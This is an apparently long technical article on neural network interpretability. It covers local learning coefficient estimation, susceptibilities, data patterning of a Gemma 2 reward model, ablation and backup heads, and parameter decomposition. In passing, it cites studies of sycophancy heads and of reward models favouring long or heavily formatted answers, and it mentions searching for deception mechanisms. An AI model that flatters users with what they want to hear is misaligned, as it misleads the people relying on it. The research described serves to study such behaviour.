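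Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Rescaling a neuron or rotating the residual stream therefore has no effect on it. Such a change can stretch or squeeze the volume only by a bounded factor, which alters c but not λ. However, the LLC doesn't measure steepness. The loss 100u² + v² has the same LLC as u² + v², although its low-loss area is ten times smaller at every ε.

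### Why the exponent matters to a Bayesian learner

Gradient descent ends at a single parameter setting. A Bayesian learner keeps all of them and weights each by its initial plausibility and by how well it predicted the data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. After n examples, the total weight of the region around a solution with average loss L is roughly proportional to

exp(−nL) × n^(−λ).

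Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior gives more weight to those with a lower LLC. If the LLCs of two such solutions differ by 1, then after 1,000 examples the more degenerate solution has about 1,000 times the weight, apart from a constant factor.

With enough data, the more accurate solution gets most of the weight, even if it is less degenerate. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. The two have equal weight when 0.01n = 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples. Before that point, most of the weight is on the more degenerate solution, and after it the weight quickly moves to the more accurate one. Researchers who use the theory think the sudden changes that occur during neural network training may be related to this switch.

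### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the loss at randomly sampled nearby settings:

1. Define a probability density over settings w that is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − θ|²). The first term favours a low loss, and the second keeps w near θ. Setting β to 1/log n flattens the density, which is why it is called a tempered posterior.
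2. Start at θ and take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient downhill on a small batch of data, moves slightly back towards θ and adds random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and each step costs about as much as a training step.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at θ and multiply the difference by nβ.

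With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72.

A single direction, u, shows why this works. If the loss rises as u² and the density is proportional to exp(−nβu²), the average of nβu² is 1/2. If the loss rises as u⁴, with the density changed to match, the average of nβu⁴ is 1/4. A flat direction contributes 0. These are the same contributions as in the volume law.

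The pull towards θ distorts the result for shallow directions. When the loss rises by ½hu², the contribution is

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature h = 1 contributes 0.495, close to the correct 0.5, but one with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.25. The estimate can therefore treat a shallow direction as partly flat, and it depends on the researcher's choice of γ.

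Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their matrices and whose exact LLCs are known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. When they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. The true LLC of this network is unknown, so the result is better evidence that the estimates can be used to compare similar runs than that each estimate is accurate.

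For the same reason, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust the ranking of their estimates for transformers more than the values. They also note that the estimator assumes θ is a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. The next section covers evidence that the sampler strays too far in large models.

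### Stages of training in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model.

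The model developed in five stages. It first learned which token tends to follow which, and then common longer sequences. In the third stage, some heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token. In the fourth, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current word is "Harry", an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and copies it. It can find "Potter" because the previous-token heads have recorded at that position that "Harry" came just before. In the last stage, the model converged.

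Other training runs went through similar stages. In a second experiment, with a transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its input, statistics of the Hessian did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. This evidence shows that degeneracy and development change together, which is weaker than the title's claim that degeneracy drives development. Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence of a link.

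### The LLC of a single attention head

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part changed. Wang and colleagues therefore defined the weight-refined LLC, for which the sampler changes only the weights of one head and holds all other weights at their trained values.

Restricted LLCs need not add up to the LLC of the whole. For a loss of u² + v², each parameter alone has an LLC of 1/2, and the two together have an LLC of 1. For (u + v)², each parameter alone still has an LLC of 1/2, but the two together also have 1/2, because a change in v can cancel a change in u. Measuring heads one at a time misses any freedom that comes from changes in one head cancelling changes in another.

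The researchers computed this measure for all 16 heads of the small transformer at many points in training, then grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, without using any information about what the heads do. The groups matched the heads' roles, with distinct curves for previous-token heads, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, and heads that memorise common sequences. Among the second-layer heads, those with a higher final LLC had memorised more sequences, while those with a lower one followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching.

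The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. The researchers therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head and looked at the text where the model's predictions worsened most, the examples for this head contained more punctuation and special characters. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than the grouping, because the researchers already knew the heads' roles when they judged the groups.

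### Susceptibility

A restricted LLC gives one number per head for a whole body of text, while susceptibility shows how a head responds to each token. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from physics, where researchers learn about a material by changing its surroundings slightly and measuring its response. Here, the change is a small shift in the data, and the response is the change in the head's average excess loss under the sampler.

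Let φ be the excess loss when only the chosen head's weights differ from their trained values. Let ℓ be the loss on one token in its context, and L the average loss over all tokens. The susceptibility of the head to that token is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is taken over parameter settings from the tempered posterior. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages.

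The formula holds because giving a token slightly more weight in the data lowers the posterior probability of parameter settings that predict that token badly. If φ tends to be high at those settings, its posterior average falls. The covariance measures this tendency, so researchers can calculate the response to a change in the data without retraining the model.

As a simplified example, suppose the sampler changes one head's weights and visits two settings equally often. At the first, φ is 0.1 and ℓ − L is 1.0. At the second, φ is 0.3 and ℓ − L is 1.4. The average product is 0.26 and the product of the averages is 0.24, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Changes to the head that harm the model overall also make this token less probable, which suggests that the head helps predict it. If the two values of ℓ − L were swapped, the susceptibility would be +0.02, suggesting that the head suppresses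 the token. Baker and colleagues interpret susceptibilities this way after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

They computed susceptibilities for the same small transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. This gave a table with one row per token and one column per head. They then standardised the columns and used essentially the SVD described earlier to find the main patterns in the table for each layer.

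The largest pattern was almost the same for every head. It separated the starts of words from their ends and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads that carry out induction from the other eleven. Repeated sequences and word endings were at opposite ends of this pattern. The same split appeared in all four training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

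Susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in loss after deleting a head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information. It also means that a large susceptibility does not reliably predict the effect of deleting the head. The method needs a separate sampling run for each head, and researchers understand little about how the sampler's settings affect the results.

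### Clusters of tokens and the loss kernel

If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their susceptibilities should be similar across all heads. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this idea to look for patterns nobody had listed in advance. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 pairs, each made up of a context and the token that follows it, for every head of Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. They then linked each pair to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many links inside and few to the outside.

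The search found 510 clusters. One contained words that start sentences, such as "Finally" and "Thus". Another contained the 2 in expressions such as "a**2", and a third contained the commas in lists of email addresses. Identical tokens could fall into different clusters depending on their use. For example, full stops used as decimal points were in one cluster, and those that ended sentences were in another.

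About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These checks suggest that most of the clusters are not artefacts of one small model, but they don't establish what the unmatched half represents. A cluster also identifies tokens that the model treats alike without explaining how the model computes them.

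The loss kernel is a simpler way to compare inputs that doesn't require choosing a part of the network. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) define it in *The Loss Kernel* as the covariance between the losses on two inputs while the sampler moves the parameters. If the same changes to the weights raise the loss on both inputs, the covariance is positive. If the two inputs depend on separate sets of weights, theory predicts a covariance of zero.

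To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer to do both addition and division modulo 97. Covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each task. The test is not conclusive, because nobody had established that the network used separate weights for the two tasks. In the image classifier Inception-v1, the kernel grouped 10,000 photographs in a way that largely followed a dictionary's hierarchy of animals and objects.

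### Patterning: choosing data to change the network

Susceptibilities predict how a small change in the data affects chosen measurements of the network. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards to find data that produces a desired change. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, with one row per measurement and one column per kind of data, then

change in measurements = χ × change in data weights.

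Suppose adding one unit of computer code raises measurement A by 2 and does not change B, and adding one unit of legal text raises both by 1. To raise B by 1 without changing A, we add one unit of legal text and remove half a unit of code. There are usually far more pieces of data than measurements, so many different changes to the data would produce the same result. The method uses the pseudoinverse of χ, which selects the smallest of these changes.

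Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction heads. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction pattern made the heads form earlier in training, and giving those tokens less weight made the heads form later or not at all.

They then trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has two of each but is not properly nested. The researchers chose data weights that raised the LLC of the unwanted rule, since the theory predicts that a higher LLC makes a solution less likely. Retraining on the reweighted data shifted the share of models that learned each rule.

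In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the method to a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice*, a reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Reward models, which score answers to help train chatbots, often prefer long or heavily formatted ones. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this by having the model pick the correct answer from two. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard part.

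The researchers calculated how each training pair affected the model's loss on the parts of RM-Bench. They chose weights that should worsen Easy and improve Hard, then retrained the model. One version used three measurements, one for each level of difficulty, and another used fifteen, which also separated subjects such as coding and safety. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs:

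| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three measurements | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen measurements | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three measurements, the gain of 14.2 points on Hard almost equals the loss of 14.0 on Easy. The model relied less on style, as intended, but was not more accurate overall. RM-Bench also supplied the targets, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, and accuracy fell there in both versions. The experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities can steer retraining in a chosen direction at this scale, but weaker evidence that the retrained model is a better judge of answers.

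Each weight belongs to a particular training pair, so the researchers could investigate side effects. The first version did much worse on safety questions that a model should answer. They traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the link by ablating those pairs. Weights computed on the 9B model also worked on the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the weights mostly reflect properties of the data. The researchers measured losses of the whole model, so the results do not test whether susceptibilities correctly describe individual heads.

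### Does gradient descent follow the theory?

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent prefers the same solutions. Gradient descent follows a single path and can remain at one solution even if the posterior would put far more weight on another. Levine lists the connection between the two kinds of learning as an open problem, and Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis. There is some reason to expect a connection, because training on small random batches makes gradient descent noisy, and under some conditions noisy gradient descent behaves much like the sampler used to estimate the LLC.

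In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies this in small networks that add numbers and take the remainder, and whose neurons square their inputs. It derives formulas for these networks' LLC. In a typical solution, a neuron with d incoming and p outgoing weights adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC. The 1 is subtracted because the neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

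Cullen and colleagues argue that the posterior favours the generalising solution because it has a lower LLC than the memorising one. The estimated LLC also tracked the start of generalisation during training. But the difference in LLC alone cannot explain the long delay before generalisation, since the amount of data stays fixed throughout. They attribute the timing to the dynamics of optimisation, which the LLC does not describe.

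The objection matters most when researchers use the LLC to predict which solution training will find, as in the bracket experiment. That experiment used ordinary training and its results moved in the predicted direction, which supports the connection in one simple case. Researchers don't need the connection when they use the LLC or susceptibilities only to describe a trained network, because the volume of good settings near that network is the same however training reached it.

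A low LLC also does not guarantee that a network computes something simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Let f₁ return its input unchanged and let f₂ be a table of random answers. If f₁ is correct, the best setting is w = 1, where a small change in w produces a proportional error, so the loss rises as the square of the change and the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the best setting is w = 0, where the error grows as w⁸ and the loss as w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. A Bayesian learner with this model would be biased towards the random table. Lau and colleagues think that real networks may behave differently, because their parameters specify an algorithm instead of blending two fixed functions, but leave this question to future research.

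## Checking these measures by removing network parts

Removing an attention head or an MLP block is a much larger change than curvature and the LLC describe, so researchers have to check whether these measures predict its effect.

### Two duplicate parts

Suppose two parts do the same job, and the output is a + b − ab, where a and b are the parts' strengths. When both strengths are 1, the output is 1. Setting either strength to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

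Ji and colleagues use this example to show what local measures can miss. If u and v are the changes in a and b, the output is 1 − uv and its squared error is u²v². Every second derivative of this error is zero at the trained setting, so the Hessian does not show that either part matters. Each part's own LLC is also zero, because changing one part alone never causes an error. But the LLC of the pair is 1/2, and the mixed second derivative of the output itself is −1. Local measures can therefore detect the backup, but only if they change both parts.

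The LLC does not measure steepness, so it can be the same for parameters whose removal has very different effects. For example, suppose a model predicts a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centred at sθ, and training has set θ to 1. The LLC is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting θ to 0 causes a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 when s is 0.1 and 50 when s is 10. The curvature is s², which does distinguish these cases, so we should expect curvature to predict the effect of a removal better than a count of constrained directions does.

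### A circuit found without geometry

To test this in a real model, Ji and colleagues needed a behaviour whose mechanism they could identify by interventions alone. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with four bracket types. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closing the most recently opened one first.

The trained model predicts the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

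The researchers ablated each of the model's 144 parts, then restored parts to an ablated model until most of the ability returned. After further tests, they assigned roles to 26 parts, such as updating the stack or reading which bracket type comes next. As a check, they deleted the 24 stack-carrying directions from the outputs of the early parts. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting 24 random directions instead left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

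The bracket circuit may not be the only valid one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. When two connections can replace each other, a search that prunes one at a time keeps one and drops the other, and small differences in the input can determine which. Some of the 118 parts outside the bracket circuit may therefore do the same work as parts inside it.

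### Fisher, quartic and mixed terms

Ji and colleagues moved each part's parameters in random directions and measured the KL divergence from the trained model. The size of a move, r, is relative to the typical weight in each matrix, so r = 0.1 shifts weights by about 10% of that size. A move and its opposite are equally likely, so the odd powers of r cancel on average:

average divergence ≈ Ar² + Br⁴.

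A is half the sum of the Fisher matrix's diagonal entries (its trace). B is the quartic coefficient, which measures how the loss departs from a parabola. For a single parameter with divergence u²/2 + cu⁴, A is 1/2 for every c, and B is 3c. If c = 1 and r = 0.1, the first term, Ar², is 0.005 and the second, Br⁴, is 0.0003.

When two parts move together, the divergence also has mixed terms, which make up the interaction. The off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix give the first mixed term. The researchers measured the interaction beyond this term using the interaction curvature, which is the part of the joint change in the predictions that no combination of the separate changes can produce.

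Two models can have identical curvature and react very differently when two parts are removed together. One example is a model with eight possible outputs, one for each choice of x, y and z as +1 or −1. Each output's logit is ax + by + κabz, where a and b are the changes in two parts' strengths, and a change of −1 removes a part. The Fisher matrix, which gives the curvature, is the same at a = b = 0 for every κ. But the interaction from removing both parts is log cosh κ, which is 0 when κ is 0, 0.43 when κ is 1 and 1.33 when κ is 2.

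### Why the samples must stay close

The expansion holds only where the predictions barely change, so a sample counted only if the divergence stayed below 0.02, the loss changed by at most 0.1, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, and no matrix moved by more than half its typical weight. At r = 0.025, almost every sample met these limits, and the Fisher term alone predicted the average divergence to within 0.04%. At r = 0.4, its prediction was off by about 10%.

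The sampler that researchers normally use to estimate the LLC exceeded the limits in all 48 runs at each of its standard settings. With a step size of 0.00001, the random noise from 160 steps has a typical size of √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, which moved the weights by about three times their usual size. With a step size of 0.0001, they moved by about seven times.

A stronger pull towards the trained parameters doesn't solve the problem, because keeping the samples close enough required raising the pull from 100 to about 700,000, and the loss then had almost no effect on where the samples went. At the standard settings, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true LLC can't be negative. The gradient steps had in effect fine-tuned the model on the sample text, so the average loss fell below its starting value.

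These tests cast doubt on reading estimates like those in the previous section as local geometry in models with a billion or more parameters, unless researchers check how far the samples moved. They don't show that the estimates for the three-million-parameter transformer are wrong, since Ji and colleagues did not repeat them. The doubt applies less to the reward-model experiment, because its predictions about retraining were in the right direction regardless of what the sampler measured.

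Within these limits, singular learning theory added little to curvature. The quartic term typically changed the estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) by about 0.03%. Increasing the weight on the loss made more directions count as constrained, and the estimate grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in that weight. The LLC is defined as a limiting value, but the estimates never converged to one.

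### Removing one part at a time

At the end of training, the rank correlation between a part's LLC estimate and the divergence caused by setting its output to zero was 0.64. It was 0.80 among the 16 MLP blocks and 0.51 among the 128 heads. Ranking the parts by Fisher trace gave almost the same order as ranking them by LLC estimate, with a correlation of 0.997, so these results in effect relate curvature to the divergence.

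The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and to −0.18 for heads alone. That sample had only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. The correlation also depended on the choice of scale. When the researchers moved every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix, the correlations were 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The theory does not determine which scale is right, so 0.64 partly reflects the researchers' choice.

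They also followed each part through the model's 154 public checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and compared changes in its Fisher trace with changes in the effect of removing it. After accounting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of parts.

Much of this agreement comes from a trend that all parts share. Replacing a part's own removal effect with the median effect of all parts gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, and replacing it with the effect of another part chosen at random gave 0.26. The correlation was only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49). The Fisher trace is therefore a better guide to when parts in general become important than to which particular parts become important.

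Curvature was much more specific to each part along the direction that scales the part's whole output slightly up or down. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the part's own removal effect and 0.12 with the median effect. The high correlation is partly expected, because removing a part continues the same change until the output reaches zero. Still, it shows that a small reduction can predict the effect of a full removal, which a quadratic approximation doesn't guarantee. This measure would not reveal the duplicate parts in the first example.

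### Eight heads that act as a group

The eight heads of layer 0 come close to that example. Ji and colleagues measured the logit of the right closing bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one, which was about 3.5 in the intact model at the last two checkpoints below:

| Training step | Drop after removing all eight | Sum of eight separate drops | Interaction | Joint LLC estimate compared with the sum |
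|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | +1.46 | 1.7% lower |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | +2.72 | 2.1% lower |
| 143,000 (final) | 1.56 | 1.33 | +0.23 | 5.8% lower |

At step 32,000, removing all eight heads together eliminated most of the model's preference for the right bracket, although removing any one of them had little effect. By the end of training, the drops from removing each head separately added up to most of the drop from removing all eight.

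The sum of the heads' Fisher traces did not show how important the group was. When effects were measured by the logit difference, changes in this sum had a correlation of 0.22 with changes in the summed single effects and 0.03 with changes in the joint effect, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The first correlation was 0.71 when the single effects were measured by KL divergence, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 0.03. The result fits the theory, but one group of heads is not enough to show how large the difference is.

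The joint LLC estimate did not reveal the redundancy either. When the heads constrain the same outputs, the joint LLC is lower than the sum of their separate LLCs, as with (u + v)². But the gap between the estimates was largest at the final checkpoint, when the removal interaction was smallest, and the gaps at the two earlier checkpoints were within sampling error.

### Removing two parts

The researchers compared 43 pairs from the circuit, 28 of them within layer 0, with 43 control pairs of the same types. KL divergence produces an interaction even when the effects on the logits are additive, as the earlier example of (u + v)² shows. The researchers therefore subtracted the interaction that a model with additive logits would have.

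They then tested whether the interaction curvature rose and fell with the remaining interaction during training, after accounting for the Fisher matrix, the loss and the training step. The median correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for the control pairs. The result is consistent but weak, since a correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation in ranks. Local measurements of pairs contain some information that curvature does not, but far too little to replace removing the pairs.

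### Backup heads

The best-studied backups are among the eleven heads that help GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three heads that mainly supply the name lowers the model's preference for it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The other eight compensate for most of the loss by raising their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight at their original outputs lowers the preference by a further 0.57.

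*Conditional Co-Ablation* looked for such backups by removing the three main heads and measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grew. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The paper also proves that a dormant backup and a useless part can have the same activation, derivatives and single-ablation effect.

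The proof covers measurements of one part at a time, so it does not rule out local measures of pairs. Gradients also worked well, scoring 0.94, when the researchers compared their values before and after removing the main heads. But this method requires knowing which heads are the main ones, because removing three others that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, the growth in a head's effect correlated only weakly with how much of the damage that head repaired (average rank correlation 0.12).

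Backups also occur in ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested the attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after the head partly made up for its loss, but the output usually still changed slightly.

Some repair happens because a part suppresses the answer less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the main heads are removed, the model predicts that name less strongly, so these two heads lower its logit less.

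In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that repair in general is a standing connection of this kind. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters classifying statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. They weakened these neurons' signal in steps until it was fully reversed, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. Of these contributions, 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against the signal. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

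If this account is right, even a small change to the main neurons should expose their backups. The evidence comes mostly from one task. The researchers selected the 81 neurons because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line.

### When removing a group does less damage than expected

Removing parts together can also do less damage than the sum of removing them separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied groups of heads that contain induction heads. In four models, the damage from removing the whole group was well below the combined damage from removing the five main induction heads and the rest of the group separately. This is the negative interaction that arises when both sets are necessary.

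*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found both patterns while studying heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing six heads together produced only 17% to 24% of the sum of the KL divergences from removing each one alone. Removing a set of ten produced 96% of the sum for one form of sycophancy and 127% to 148% for two others. Overlapping damage explains the six-head result better than the paper's own explanation, that the heads compensate for one another, because heads can't compensate once all of them are gone. The 127% to 148% results are hard to interpret because KL divergence can exceed the sum even when the effects on the logits are additive.

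### What replaces the removed part

The choice of replacement value can change the size and even the sign of an interaction. Take the earlier system that multiplies 3 by 3, and let parts A and B supply the two numbers. The table shows how the result changes from 9:

| Replacement | Change A | Change B | Change both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | −9 | −9 | −9 | +9 |
| The mean, 2, for both | −3 | −3 | −5 | +1 |
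| 4 for A and 1 for B, from another input | +3 | −6 | −5 | −2 |

As before, the interaction is the product of the two changes. If we take both replacement values from the same other input and average over many such inputs, the interaction is +1 plus the covariance of the two outputs. Resampling therefore gives a different result from mean replacement whenever the two outputs are correlated.

The measured importance of Pythia-1B's layer-0 heads depends on how they are removed. On artificial bracket strings, setting all eight heads to zero lowered the logit difference by 1.78, but replacing each with its average at the same position lowered it by only 0.14. On natural text, zeroing lowered it by 2.28 and mean replacement by 1.69. Ji and colleagues conclude that, on the artificial strings, later parts of the network depend mostly on the heads' average output at each position, which mean replacement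 preserves, while on natural text they depend on the output varying with the input. Using only mean replacement on the artificial strings would therefore have made the heads seem unimportant.

Setting an activation to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement is true, so we can measure the signal as the activation minus 2. The signal is then +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero changes the signal to −2 in both cases, which doubles its size on both statements and also reverses it on the true one.

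Ahmad and colleagues find that mean replacement is close to neutral on average but not for every pair of statements. The result of resampling depends on which input supplies the new value. If backups respond in proportion to the signal, as Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest, studies that use different replacements will measure different amounts of repair in the same model. It is more reliable to vary the strength of the ablation and check whether the conclusion holds at every strength. Some of the decomposition methods in the next section also search for the most damaging combination of ablations.

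## Splitting the parameters into components

Attention heads and MLP blocks are convenient to remove because the architecture defines them, but nothing in training makes each of them do a single job. Parameter decomposition searches for pieces that do. It writes the trained parameter vector θ as a sum of parameter components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component is a vector in parameter space, with one entry for every parameter. The aim is to choose components so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. In the earlier example, the direction that stores the fact that the sky is blue would be one component.

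The earlier pentagon of five features gives a small example. Suppose a network squeezes five inputs into two activations and then tries to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx − 0.31).

The five columns of W are the directions to the corners of the pentagon. We can write W as a sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the other four to zero. If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Keeping only the first matrix gives the same output. So does keeping the first and any of the others, because the subtraction and the ReLU remove the interference they add. Removing the first matrix makes the output zero.

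### Four requirements

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues set four requirements for a decomposition. Dropping any one of them lets in a decomposition that explains nothing:

| Requirement | Meaning | What passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sums to the original | The components add up to the trained parameters | A different network with the same outputs |
| Minimal | Each input needs as few components as possible | Any split at all, such as one component per weight |
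| Mechanistically faithful | The needed components give the right output whichever of the others stay in | A lookup table with one component per input |
| Simple | Each component contains as little machinery as possible | The whole network as a single component |

The components must sum to the network's actual weights because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, if f(x) = w₁w₂x has weights (2, 0.5), components that summed to (−1, −1) would reproduce every output, even though the network does not have those weights.

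Minimality rests on the assumption that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. When Braun and colleagues announced their latest method, a reader objected that the mechanisms most worth finding, such as those behind deception, may be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find a mechanism the model uses on nearly every token, but would have trouble separating several such mechanisms in the same layer. If the model always uses two mechanisms together, minimality gives no reason to separate them.

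### Why any combination must be removable

Removing all the unneeded components at once tests only one combination. If components A and B cancel on some input, like the earlier pair of weights that add and subtract 5, this test would count both as unneeded. Mechanistic faithfulness requires counting both as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output.

The difference matters when we combine explanations. Say a second input needs A but not B, and we want a smaller network that handles both inputs. We keep every component that either input needs. Under the looser test, we keep A and drop B, which makes the output on the first input wrong by 5. Under the stricter test, the first input's list already includes both components, so the combined network gets both inputs right. Braun and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that explanations of single inputs should add up to explanations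 of the network's behaviour on larger bodies of text.

They also describe a lookup table that would pass the looser test. It has one component for every training input, built to give the right output on that input alone, plus a filler component that makes the total equal the trained parameters. Take a layer that returns its two inputs unchanged, so that its matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose there are three training inputs:

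| Component | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| For the input (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| For the input (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| For the input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Filler | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The four matrices add up to the original, and each input gets the right output from its own component alone. A split that reflects how the layer works has two components, each passing on one coordinate, and the input (1, 1) needs both. By the looser test, the lookup table therefore looks like the better description, although it doesn't explain how the layer works.

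The stricter rule reverses this. If we leave in the component for (1, 0) while processing (1, 1), the output becomes (2, 1). Leaving in the filler as well would cancel the error. Neither can be removed without the other, so both count as needed. The table now uses three components on this input, while the honest split uses two.

### Feature splitting and transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative to splitting the weights. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates one layer of a model, usually an MLP block. It takes the layer's input, activates a few features from a long list, and outputs the sum of one vector per active feature.

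Lengthening a transcoder's list of features tends to produce narrower features, a problem called feature splitting. A layer that returns its inputs unchanged performs one simple operation, but a transcoder can keep adding features that cover smaller and smaller ranges of its input. The number of features then depends on the length of the list as well as on the layer.

Braun and colleagues argued in 2025 that the number of parameter components cannot grow in this way because the components have to sum to the original weights. The lookup table shows that this requirement alone does not prevent the growth, since a filler can always correct the total. Adding the any-combination rule prevents it, because every surplus component then interferes with inputs it was not built for.

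A transcoder also learns new weights, so it may reproduce a layer's outputs by a different computation. Any selection of parameter components, by contrast, is a possible setting of the original network's parameters. The disadvantage of components is that we cannot tell from one layer whether one is active. A transcoder feature is active when its value passes a threshold, while a component counts as active if removing it would change the network's output, which depends on later layers.

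### APD: whole-network components

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) was the first of three methods from largely the same group of researchers. Braun and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. Every component has its own value for every parameter in the network, so it can combine weights from several layers. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on an input and compute the gradient of its outputs with respect to all the parameters.
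2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each component affects the outputs. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Add up the components with the highest attributions and run the network with this sum as its parameters. The researcher fixes the number of components to keep across each batch of inputs.
4. Adjust the components so that the second output moves closer to the first and the sum of all components stays close to the trained parameters.

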